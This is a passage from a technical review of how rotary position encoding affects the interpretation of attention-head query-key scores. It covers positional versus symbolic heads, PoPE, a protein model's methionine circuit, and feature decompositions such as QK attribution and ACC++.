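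Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave more extreme results. Its head 9 in layer 22 was 71% to 80% accurate on PARARULE Plus, well above the model's output. On one-step questions from Extended-Multi-LogiEval, the same head was right only 24% of the time. A head with no relevant information would get about 50% on balanced questions, so this head's scores carried a lot of information but usually favored the wrong answer.

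Tulchinskii and colleagues call heads like this "inverse-logic" heads and find them in the same layers as the accurate ones. Another example, head 16 in layer 22 of the DeepSeek model, was among the best on ProntoQA-OOD but wrong about two thirds to three quarters of the time on PARARULE Plus. A head that tracked validity shouldn't start favoring wrong answers when the style of the questions changes. These heads seem more likely to respond to something that accompanies true statements in one dataset and false ones in another, such as how the premises use negation. Tulchinskii and colleagues warn in their limitations section that careless calibration can select heads that exploit the phrasing of the questions.

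The choice of calibration data therefore matters a lot. Tulchinskii and colleagues also selected heads on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, and on a mixture of FOLIO and ProntoQA-OOD. They conclude that the mixture gives the best average accuracy on PARARULE Plus, but their figures don't support this. Averaged over five heads and four depths, accuracy is about 59% for heads chosen on FOLIO and about 49% for those chosen on either ProntoQA-OOD or the mixture. Two inverse heads lower the mixture's average.

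Obozov and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they used the score to choose between whole solutions. They had Llama-3.1-8B write eight solutions to each problem and compared the query at the end of each solution with the key at the end of the problem. The distance argument is much stronger here than in the true-or-false task, because solutions of different lengths end at different distances from the problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, choosing by agreement among the solutions was right 32.0% of the time. Choosing by the unrotated score was right 53.8% of the time with a head chosen on MATH-500, but only 40.2% with a head chosen on their variant of Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam itself, no head beat agreement by more than 1.5 points.

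## The view that position is part of what a head computes

Tulchinskii and colleagues leave out the rotation because distance has nothing to do with which answer option is right. But some heads choose tokens entirely by distance, and others combine distance with meaning. On the opposing view, an unrotated score misdescribes these heads, because the model compares queries and keys only after rotating them.

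### Heads that find a token by its place

A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token before the current one, and a diagonal head puts most of its weight on the current token. Barbero and colleagues found both kinds in the first layer of Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, and another diagonal head in its last layer. The purpose of diagonal heads is unclear, since the residual stream already carries each token's vector forward. Previous-token heads are known to record at each position which token came before it, and induction heads in later layers depend on this record for their copying.

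No single head can build a previous-token or diagonal pattern without positional information. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a start token followed by the same word twice. The two copies have identical keys, so they get the same logit, and neither can receive half the weight. A previous-token or diagonal head has to put almost all of its weight on one of them. The proof only covers a head working alone. A later head could use positional information that earlier layers computed, but Gemma already has heads with these patterns in its first layer.

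With RoPE, the pattern is easy to build. Give every token the same query $\psi$, and give every token the same key, which is $\psi$ turned through one position's worth of angle. In a single coordinate pair, the logit for a token $s$ places back is then

$$|\psi|^2\cos\big((s-1)\theta\big)$$

This score is largest at $s=1$, the previous token. With one fast pair, the peak nearly repeats about every six tokens, but adding pairs with other speeds weakens the repeats. The unrotated score is $|\psi|^2\cos\theta$ for every token in the text, so all the tokens tie even though the head always picks the same relative position.

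Gemma's previous-token head follows this construction only roughly, but it clearly scores the previous token above the current one. Over seven tokens that Barbero and colleagues measured, the logit for the previous token was between 13.7 and 35.3, while that for the current token was between −1.5 and 5.2.

### Slash patterns

In a grid of attention weights, with a row for each current token and a column for each token it can attend to, a head that always attends the same distance back produces a slanted line. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such heads using 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. They counted a head if its weight at one fixed distance averaged at least 0.1. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had such heads at distances below five tokens.

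The pattern persisted when Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens. Most of the heads kept more than half of their average weight on the line, and many put more weight there than before. Where these heads attend evidently depends little on the content of the text.

This happens because, before rotation, either the queries or the keys in these heads lie mostly along a single direction, which accounted for more than 90% of their total squared length on average in each model. If all the keys are nearly the same, their unrotated scores are nearly the same too, so only the rotation separates one token from another. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, a single direction dominates because the token embeddings all point partly in a shared direction, which the head's query and key matrices pick out.

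Cheng and colleagues conclude that content has almost no effect on the attention of these heads. That conclusion is slightly too strong where only the queries are uniform, because varied keys can still produce different unrotated scores. They also tested the rotation directly by leaving about a tenth of the coordinate pairs unrotated. The weight on the line fell most when the unrotated pairs were fast ones and least when they were slow ones.

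### Positional and symbolic behaviour

A head that attends to the same place on random text is an extreme case. To describe the rest, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, ask what would happen if the earlier key vectors changed places. Fix a query and write $L(k, n)$ for the logit that key vector $k$ would get at position $n$. The head acts **positionally** on an input if, for every rearrangement $\pi$ of the earlier positions,

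$$L(k_{\pi(n)}, n) = L(k_n, n)$$

The logit at each position then stays the same whichever key stands there, a property called invariance. The head acts **symbolically** if

$$L(k_n, \pi(n)) = L(k_n, n)$$

Each key's logit then moves with the key, which is called equivariance. Both definitions apply to a head on a particular input, so the same head can behave differently on another input.

A head with no positional encoding acts symbolically on every input, because its logits don't depend on position. The unrotated score therefore makes every head look symbolic, even a previous-token head.

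The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this can mislead. The query was at position 4, key A at position 1 and key B at position 3. The table gives the logit each key would get at position 1 and at position 3.

| | At position 1 | At position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key A | 0.14 | 1.76 |
| Key B | 0.11 | 1.32 |

In the original order, the logits are 0.14 for A and 1.32 for B. If the keys swap places, the logits become 1.76 for A and 0.11 for B. The nearer key gets the higher logit both times, so the head attends mostly by position here. The unrotated scores are 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B in both orders, so A always scores higher without the rotation.

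### Why a focused head can't be both

Urrutia and colleagues prove an exclusion theorem: a head can act both positionally and symbolically on an input only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same logit. The table shows why. A symbolic head has equal numbers within each row, and a positional head has equal numbers within each column. If a head is both, the number stays the same along A's row from position 1 to the second column, and then down that column to B at position 3. The two logits are therefore equal, and the same argument works for any other pair of tokens.

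The theorem also covers heads that only approximately fit the definitions. Let $P$ be the average squared change in a logit when a random key takes over a position, and $S$ the average squared change when a key moves to a random position. The head's actual logits $\lambda$ for the earlier tokens then satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le P + S$$

The proof picks two positions at random. The variance of the logits is half the average squared difference between the two positions' logits, and each difference is the sum of the two steps just described. The inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ then gives the bound. In the example, $P$ is about 0.05, $S$ is about 1.02 and the variance is about 0.35. If both $P$ and $S$ were tiny, the logits could hardly differ, and attention would be almost uniform.

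The theorem allows a head to be far from both purely positional and purely symbolic, and some tasks require this. Suppose a head has to find the most recent mention of a name that occurs twice. It must recognise the name, which a purely positional head can't do, and prefer the later mention, which a purely symbolic head can't do. Urrutia and colleagues show that two coordinate pairs are enough. One has a rotation angle of zero and matches the name, while the other rotates slowly and adds a small bonus for nearness, without which the two mentions would tie.

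### Fast pairs for place, slow pairs for content

Urrutia and colleagues measured these behaviours in real models with prompts containing 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's colour. They swapped pairs of statements and compared the attention weights before and after. A head got a high positional score if its weights stayed at the same positions, and a high symbolic score if they moved with the statements. In Gemma-2-2B, early layers tended to be positional and late layers symbolic. The balance also depended on the relevant statement's position in the prompt.

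They then treated each coordinate pair as a separate small head. Slow pairs were mostly symbolic, and moderately fast pairs were mostly positional. The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means their attention was close to uniform. Two Llama-3.2 models and two Qwen2 models gave similar results.

This differs slightly from the findings of Barbero and colleagues, who trace Gemma 7B's previous-token and diagonal heads to the fastest pairs. The difference is probably because Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over whole statements. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens, so its peaks would largely cancel out within a statement.

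For most heads, the slow pairs seem to matter more. Barbero and colleagues measured the length of queries and keys in each pair and found that Gemma 7B uses mainly the slow pairs, though it uses fast pairs more in the first and last layers. Llama 3.1 8B also favours slow pairs. In the film question, the slowest pairs would barely turn over the 37 tokens between the first and last options. If a head relied only on such pairs, its unrotated scores would rank the options almost exactly as its logits do.

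Some heads use both slow and fast pairs. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. A slow pair produces this default by adding about 25 to the start token's logit and subtracting about 85 from the logits of ordinary tokens. Barbero and colleagues calculated these contributions without the rotation, which is reasonable because this pair turns by only about 1.6 radians over the model's 8,000-token context. Fast pairs detect the apostrophe one place back. An unrotated score would capture the default well, but it could not directly distinguish an apostrophe one token back from one forty tokens back.

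### Positional heads on longer texts

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, studied when a model needs each kind of head. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer on two similar puzzles. In the number puzzle, each number specifies how many places to jump back. In the letter puzzle, each pair of letters specifies which earlier pair to jump to. Each puzzle takes up to four jumps.

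The model reached its best accuracy once its heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. It needed only symbolic heads for the letter puzzle, but the number puzzle required positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the result through the remaining layers. Because the jumps depended on position, unrotated scores would not show what the positional heads did.

Positional heads did much worse on longer inputs. Accuracy on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% for sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while accuracy on the number puzzle collapsed almost at once. Urrutia and colleagues explain this with a two-dimensional construction in which the head represents each position as a direction in a circle. With $n$ positions, neighbouring directions can be at most $2\pi/n$ apart, so the gap between the best and second-best logits is at most

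$$1-\cos(2\pi/n) \le \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

That is about 0.02 for 32 positions and 0.002 for 100. A symbolic head only needs to distinguish its symbols, and text length barely affects this if the rotation is slow enough. The bound is specific to that construction, and a real head with many pairs is less constrained.

GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all answering without written reasoning, showed a similar contrast on one-jump versions of the puzzles. With 100 tokens, accuracy was below 10% on the number puzzle and above 65% on the letter puzzle. This fits the theory, but accuracy alone doesn't show which heads the models used.

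### How content sets a preferred distance

It would be convenient if RoPE multiplied a pure content score by a pure distance factor. Leaving out the rotation would then recover the content score. But the formula derived earlier doesn't separate in this way. For a token $s$ places back, one coordinate pair contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\,\cos\big(s\theta - (\alpha_k - \alpha_q)\big)$$

where $\alpha_q$ and $\alpha_k$ are the directions of the query and key before rotation. The contribution peaks at the distance $s^* = (\alpha_k - \alpha_q)/\theta$, give or take full turns. The lengths set how strong the match can be, and the directions set how far back it is strongest. The head computes both from the residual stream, so a change in content can move the preferred distance. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call this a confound between the "what" and the "where".

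In a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.5 radians per position, a key that points 1 radian ahead of the query before rotation contributes most when it is two places back. A key of the same length that points 1.5 radians ahead contributes most when it is three places back. At those distances, each key contributes the full product of its length and the query's. Without the rotation, the first would contribute 54% of that product and the second 7%.

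Leaving out the rotation is equivalent to placing every key at the query's own position, a distance of zero. If two keys match the query's content equally well, the one whose score peaks at a distance further from zero can still get a lower unrotated score. An unrotated ranking can therefore reflect the distances at which keys score highest, even though the calculation uses no positions.

Expanding the cosine shows exactly what the unrotated score omits. With $q = (q_1, q_2)$ and $k = (k_1, k_2)$, the pair's contribution equals

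$$\cos(s\theta)\,(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2) \;+\; \sin(s\theta)\,(q_1k_2 - q_2k_1)$$

The unrotated score contains only the first bracket. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) set the second bracket to zero in a previous-token head identified beforehand. This eliminated induction in all three RoPE models tested (Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B), even though the first bracket and its cosine factor remained. The result is strong evidence that previous-token heads depend on the second bracket, but it doesn't show that heads which select by meaning depend on it in the same way.

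### An encoding that separates content from distance

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose a different encoding, PoPE (Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding). It turns each coordinate of the query and key into a non-negative strength, $\mu = \ln(1+e^x)$, and lets position alone set the angle. Apart from scaling, the logit is

$$\sum_{c=1}^{d} \mu_{q,c}\,\mu_{k,c}\,\cos\big((n-m)\theta_c + \beta_c\big)$$

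The model learns each offset $\beta_c$ during training and then keeps it fixed, so every frequency still has a preferred distance that the current query and key can't change. PoPE also uses $d$ frequencies instead of $d/2$. The strengths must be non-negative because a negative one would act like a half turn and let content shift the preferred distance again. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed the function that keeps the strengths non-negative, PoPE's advantage in language modelling disappeared.

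The largest difference came on a task that requires the model to use content and distance separately. The model sees a string of letters and must find, for example, the letter three places to the left of "z". Models with RoPE averaged 11% accuracy and models with PoPE 95%. The gains in ordinary language modelling were much smaller. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

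| Model size | RoPE | PoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 21.55 | 21.33 |
| 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 |
| 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 |

PoPE also improved predictions on music and human DNA. After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, PoPE models did far better than RoPE models on texts up to ten times as long, where RoPE's predictions became much worse. The letter task shows that the confound can be a serious obstacle, but its effect on ordinary text seems mild. Removing the position terms in a PoPE model would leave a cleaner measure of content, but this isn't available for existing RoPE models.

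### A protein model that predicts methionine everywhere

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) examined how ESM2-8M, a small model that fills in masked amino acids, has learned that proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine. When they masked the first amino acid, the model usually predicted methionine, even in proteins that begin with something else. They also removed the rotation from the whole circuit behind this prediction and observed what the circuit did without it.

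Head 8 in layer 6, the last layer, contributes most of the signal in favour of methionine at the masked position. It does this by attending to the start token. The start token's key and value are almost the same wherever the mask is, so the information about whether the mask is at the beginning must come from the query.

A query gets positional information both from what earlier heads wrote into the residual stream and from its own rotation. Jedryszek and Crook separated these two sources by transplanting parts of the query into runs where the mask was inside the protein.

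| Unrotated query taken from | Rotation taken from | Methionine predicted |
|---|---|---|
| First position | First position | 93% |
| First position | Inside the protein | 34% |
| Inside the protein | First position | 1% |

The unrotated query carries some of the positional information, but the head works reliably only when the right rotation goes with it.

Next, they isolated a minimal circuit by switching off the rest of the model, and ran the circuit and the full model with and without the rotation. The table shows how often each predicted methionine.

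| | Mask at first position | Mask inside the protein |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with rotation | 100% | 0% |
| Full model without rotation | 100% | 0% |
| Isolated circuit with rotation | 100% | 41% |
| Isolated circuit without rotation | 100% | 100% |

The isolated circuit predicts methionine at the beginning even without the rotation, but it avoids predicting methionine elsewhere only when the rotation is included. Anyone who studied only the unrotated circuit would conclude that it always predicts methionine, and would miss that its output depends on position.

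The full model behaves the same either way because other circuits outweigh methionine inside the protein. When Jedryszek and Crook put a growing chain of alanine after a masked first position, methionine's score stayed about constant while alanine's rose, overtaking it after nine or ten repeats. So a rotation can be essential to one circuit without changing the model's final answer.

Applying the wrong rotation had a different effect from leaving it out. When Jedryszek and Crook shifted only the query's rotation in head 8, methionine's lead rose and fell about every six tokens, which matches the period of the fastest-rotating pair. This is direct evidence that the angle affects what the head computes. But ESM2-8M has only eight million parameters and reads in both directions, so its circuits may not resemble those in large language models.

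### Removing positional encoding from a whole model

The full protein model is some evidence against the view that position is essential. Language models also work surprisingly well without rotation, at least if they are trained without it. Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on Wikipedia. Perplexity was 4.46 with RoPE and 4.86 with no positional encoding, a moderate increase. Leaving only the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated gave 4.44, slightly better than full RoPE, so the model evidently doesn't need those slow rotations.

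Positional encoding can even be removed after pretraining. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed it from pretrained language models and then briefly trained them further at their original context length. The models kept their abilities on texts of that length and handled longer ones better. Positional encoding seems mainly to help a model learn, and a trained model can apparently adapt to its absence with fairly little further training.

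This weakens the claim that language models need explicit positions, but it does little to justify using the unrotated score to describe an ordinary RoPE model. The extra training changes the weights, and therefore the queries and keys. In the retrained model, the unrotated product is the logit (apart from scaling), so it correctly describes the new heads, but the original heads may have worked quite differently. Li found similar flexibility in two-layer models trained under restrictions on how their heads could match queries with keys. These models still learned induction, though significantly later. In the finished RoPE models, removing part of the rotated match from one previous-token head, without further training, eliminated induction.

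## The view that scores must be broken into features before they explain anything

Li altered a head whose job was already known, but for most heads researchers start with only a high score between two tokens. Attention weights, attention logits and unrotated query-key scores can show which token a head favours but not why. In the film question, a head might favour "Madonna" because it is a name, because it is the second option, or because an earlier layer had already marked it as the right answer, and the score could be the same in each case. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, object that a dot product is a single number that hides how the two tokens interact. On this view, a score explains something only after researchers split it into parts they can interpret.

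### Multiplying out the score

The parts are usually features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to something recognisable, such as "this is a first name". To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each residual stream vector as a sum of a few such directions, each with its own strength. Suppose it gives

$$x_m = \sum_i s_i f_i, \qquad x_n = \sum_j t_j g_j$$

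for the current token and the token the head might read. Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are feature directions, and $s_i$ and $t_j$ are their strengths. The query-key product is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed, so a product of two sums becomes a sum of products:

$$q_m^\top k_n = \sum_i \sum_j s_i\,t_j\,\big(f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j\big)$$

The bracket depends only on the model's weights and measures how well the head matches query feature $i$ with key feature $j$. In practice, an autoencoder also leaves a constant and an error on both the query and key sides, and the sum equals the score exactly only if it includes terms for these.

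This example uses two query features and two key features, with invented strengths. The query at "Answer:" has "an answer is due" at strength 2 and "question about a singer" at strength 1. The key for Madonna has "correct answer" at strength 2 and "person's name" at strength 1. The key for Whitney Houston has only "person's name", at strength 3.5.

| Query feature and key feature | Match | Madonna | Whitney Houston |
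|---|---|---|---|
| Answer due, correct answer | 1.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Answer due, person's name | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Singer question, correct answer | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Singer question, person's name | 1.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Total score | | 7 | 7 |

The options Madonna and Whitney Houston both score 7, but Madonna's score comes mainly from being the correct answer, while Whitney Houston's comes entirely from being a name. We can also use the breakdown to predict that in a prompt where no answer was due, Madonna's score would drop to 0 and Whitney Houston's to 3.5, which can't be worked out from the totals.

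With RoPE, the rotation goes between the two weight matrices, and each term becomes

$$s_i\,t_j\,\big(f_i^\top W_Q^\top R(n-m)\, W_K\, g_j\big)$$

These terms add up to the logit, apart from scaling, but each feature pair's contribution now depends on the distance between the tokens. Suppose two feature pairs each contribute 2 before rotation, one through the fastest-rotating pair of coordinates and the other through the slowest. In both, the query and key point the same way. If the tokens are three places apart, the first contributes $2\cos(3) \approx -1.98$ after rotation, while the second still contributes almost exactly 2. Expanding the unrotated score would give both feature pairs the same contribution, although the first lowers the logit.

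### An early case in GPT-2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave an account of this kind for head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. This head lowers the probability of words the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and reduces that prediction, which leaves more probability for "war".

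The proposed match is between a predicted token on the query side and the same token on the key side. McDougall and colleagues calculated the strength of this match for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the prediction matched its own key better than any other. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might simply have matched similar vectors. When the researchers tested this by putting ordinary token vectors on both sides, the pattern was much weaker.

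One test of this rule deleted what the head read from all but the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and 95.2% of the head's effect on the model's output remained. A stricter test kept only the directions of predicted tokens in the query, and less of the effect remained. The rule therefore describes very well which tokens the head reads, but the query seems to contain more than the predicted word.

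### Query-key attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

McDougall and colleagues knew which features to try, whereas Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, list all the terms for a head and sort them by size. They call this QK attribution. The work comes from Anthropic and extends its attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on the way to an answer. The earlier graphs treated the attention weights as fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", they showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally", but not why it had attended to that word.

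A model has many heads, so the method first has to find the ones that matter for a given link between two features. Take a feature at position $n$ with direction $g$ and strength $t$, and a feature at position $m$ in the next layer with direction $h$ and strength $r$. Each head's share of the link, its **head loading**, is

$$r\,t\,\big(h^\top W_O W_V\, g\big)\,a_{m,n}$$

The attention weight $a_{m,n}$ is one factor in the loading, and the bracket measures whether the head turns the first feature into the second. A head that has a large weight but carries nothing relevant therefore gets a loading near zero. Kamath and colleagues train an autoencoder on every layer, so each link crosses only one layer of heads. Otherwise, the number of possible routes through several heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

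In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that link "Sally" to the answer combine two rules. One matches any name, and the other matches the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. They weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

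Getting this effect required steering roughly 3 to 10% of heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When the attention of all other heads was frozen, steering fewer than half as many was enough.

The example "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a single label per head can be too simple. When "Aunt Mary" appears a second time, the "Mary" feature on the query side matches the "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and the aunt-or-uncle feature matches itself. The cross terms between the two are weak, so the two matches add to the head's score almost independently.

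The antonym case uses the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which Haiku completes with "grand". A small group of heads links the features for "small" to those for "large". Weakening the "opposite" features in the heads' queries made the model much less likely to output a word for "large", and it began to produce synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

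Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on that option's tokens. They always tended to attend to correct answers, and this tendency became stronger when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened the feature at B, and in some runs also added it to A or C. They report that the results support this mechanism.

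The select-and-copy heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues describe may work the same way. If so, a high score on the right option means that earlier layers had already identified it as correct and the head only looked up the result. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the "correct answer" feature arises, because their autoencoders' reconstruction errors obscured the links from other tokens.

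Their most detailed case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, while discordance heads do so when they don't. The yellow-banana term is positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, and the signs reverse for "red". Replacing some of the "yellow" in the queries with "red" moved the attention of both groups as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the stated one.

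These tests are much stronger evidence than a readable list of terms alone, because each changes a named feature and then checks the model's behaviour. But they cover a handful of short prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play only these roles on other prompts.

### Finding features by contrast

An autoencoder has to be trained in advance, and whatever it misses becomes error. Lee and colleagues need no trained features. They compare cases where a query and key match in one respect with cases where they don't:

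$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Each average is a table of how query coordinates vary with key coordinates. Anything common to both conditions cancels.

Suppose the query is $(z, w)$, where $z$ and $w$ are each 1 or −1. The matching key is $(z, w')$ and the other key is $(-z, w')$, with $z$ independent of $w$ and $w'$. If $\rho$ is the average of $ww'$, then

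$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \rho \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & \rho \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the first coordinate is left, so the head compares $z$ along that coordinate. In a real head, features don't line up with coordinates, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of paired directions in order of importance. They keep the fewest pairs that account for 99% of the matrix's total squared size. The number of pairs kept, the rank, indicates how many dimensions the feature occupies.

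The first test of the method used a task with a known answer. A single trained head received 16 items, each built from two hidden variables and a label, and a selector that shared both variables with one item. The head had to find that item and return its label. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each variable as long as the head was large enough to represent both. Swapping the coordinates of the correct item's key with those of another item's key along the recovered directions moved all of the attention to the other item. Swapping along random directions had a much smaller effect.

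When the head had too few dimensions, it packed both variables into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered their ranks. Even with enough dimensions, the head could split a variable into smaller independent parts. The features a researcher defines may therefore differ from the ones the head uses.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that pick out list items in a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension, and swapping those five dimensions between keys moved attention from one item to another, such as from a fruit to an animal. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the head must also use something else.

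Another test used prompts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held a given object. A model can find the box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. The directions for place usually had rank 2 or 3, and those for identity 9 or 10. Changing either moved some attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it.

Because the logit is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also divide it into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. In their example, the order part somewhat favoured box B, which was wrong, while the identity part favoured box A. The final attention weights could easily hide this disagreement. The remainder is useful because it shows how much of the score the two features fail to cover. The main limitation is that a researcher has to know what to look for before building the contrast.

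### Competition between tokens

A large term in a score may have no effect on attention. In the invented example, suppose both singers had the name feature at strength 3.5. The name terms would then add 7 to both scores, and softmax would cancel them. A list of terms sorted by size would still put them near the top.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method explains the score for one pair of tokens, but explaining the attention weight also requires knowing why the head attended less to the other tokens. The terms for those tokens, including the negative terms, are available, but someone has to look through them by hand.

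*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to calculate how well each query feature matches every key feature, then applies softmax across the key features. This shortcut estimates how a query feature would distribute its attention if all the key features competed. But a real head distributes attention over the tokens in one text, and most features are absent from any given text. The key feature with the largest share in the estimate may therefore have no competitors in that text, or may be absent itself.

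Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with the actual competition. Their method, ACC++, starts from one head attending strongly to one token. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, such as heads and feed-forward layers, and splits the head's query-key matrix into its singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. Let $C_{i,n}$ be the amount that signal $i$ adds to the unscaled logit of token $n$. The credit for the weight on a chosen token $c$ is then

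$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\int_0^1 p_c(u)\Big(C_{i,c} - \sum_n C_{i,n}\,p_n(u)\Big)\,du$$

where $p_n(u)$ is the weight that token $n$ would get if every logit were multiplied by $u$. The bracket compares what the signal adds to the chosen token with what it adds to all tokens on average. If it adds the same amount everywhere, the bracket is zero, so the name terms above would get no credit.

The method then removes the signals with the most credit, one by one, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that produced those signals gives a circuit for a single prompt. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 215 links. The average was 7,086 with an older version of the method, which used a linear approximation to softmax.

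In these circuits, a head can do the same thing in response to different signals. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small attends to the person who should receive the object. If that person comes second in the opening pair, as in "Jack and Kelly", the head matches a signal that Franco and colleagues automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". If the person comes first, that signal doesn't help, and the head receives more general cues about repeated structure. The attention weight could be equally high in both cases.

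The labels should be treated with some caution. A language model wrote them after seeing texts in which each signal was strong. A separate test then checked whether a model could tell such texts from random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The share was lowest in the largest of the three models, which isn't encouraging for much larger ones.

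### Rotation inside the token vectors

Methods that split a head's query-key matrix run into a problem with RoPE, because the matrix $W_Q^\top R(n-m) W_K$ is different at every distance. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used composition scores, which measure how strongly one head's output feeds into a later head:

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\,\lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

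Here $W_1$ is the matrix the earlier head writes through, and $W_2$ is the matrix the later head reads through. In GPT-2 Small, which does not rotate queries and keys, splitting the matrices into singular directions made these scores much clearer. One direction of head 6 in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to head 9 in layer 9.

Merullo and colleagues say they couldn't calculate such scores for queries and keys in RoPE models because of non-linearities between the two. That explanation seems wrong, because RoPE's rotation is linear at any fixed distance. The difficulty is that each distance would have its own score.

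Franco and colleagues avoid the separate matrices by moving the rotation into the token vectors. They replace $x_m$ and $x_n$ with

$$\tilde x_m = W_Q^{+} R_m W_Q\, x_m, \qquad \tilde x_n = W_K^{+} R_n W_K\, x_n$$

where $R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations for the two positions. The matrix $W_Q^{+}$ is a pseudoinverse, which here means that $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ is the identity, and $W_K^{+}$ does the same for $W_K$. Multiplying by $W_Q$ gives $W_Q \tilde x_m = R_m W_Q x_m$, exactly the rotated query, and the key works the same way. The logit is therefore

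$$\ell_{m,n} = \frac{\tilde x_m^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, \tilde x_n}{\sqrt d}$$

with one fixed matrix per head. The pseudoinverses have to be numerically reliable, and Franco and colleagues checked this for the three models in their main experiments.

Some models also add learned constants, or biases, to queries and keys. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, multiply these out for GPT-2 Small, which gives four terms:

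$$x_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_n + x_m^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K x_n + b_Q^\top b_K$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every token the head can attend to, so softmax cancels them. The third favours certain keys regardless of the query, much like the constant preference for correct answers in Haiku. In a model with both biases and RoPE, such as Pythia, the rotation comes between the factors of each term, so the fourth depends only on the distance between tokens and no longer cancels. Franco and colleagues absorb the biases by replacing $x_m$ with $x_m + W_Q^{+} b_Q$, and $x_n$ likewise, before applying the rotation.

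Their formula gives the exact logit, but it makes the parts depend on absolute position. For example, a two-dimensional head might have singular directions that line up with its coordinates, and a query and key at the same position that are both $(1, 0)$ before rotation. With no rotation, the first direction contributes 1 and the second 0. Further into the text, where RoPE has rotated both vectors by a quarter turn, the contributions are 0 and 1. The logit is 1 in both places. Moving a passage deeper into a prompt can therefore change how much each direction contributes even when no logit changes, at least for the coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates faster.

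### Splitting the weights instead of the vectors

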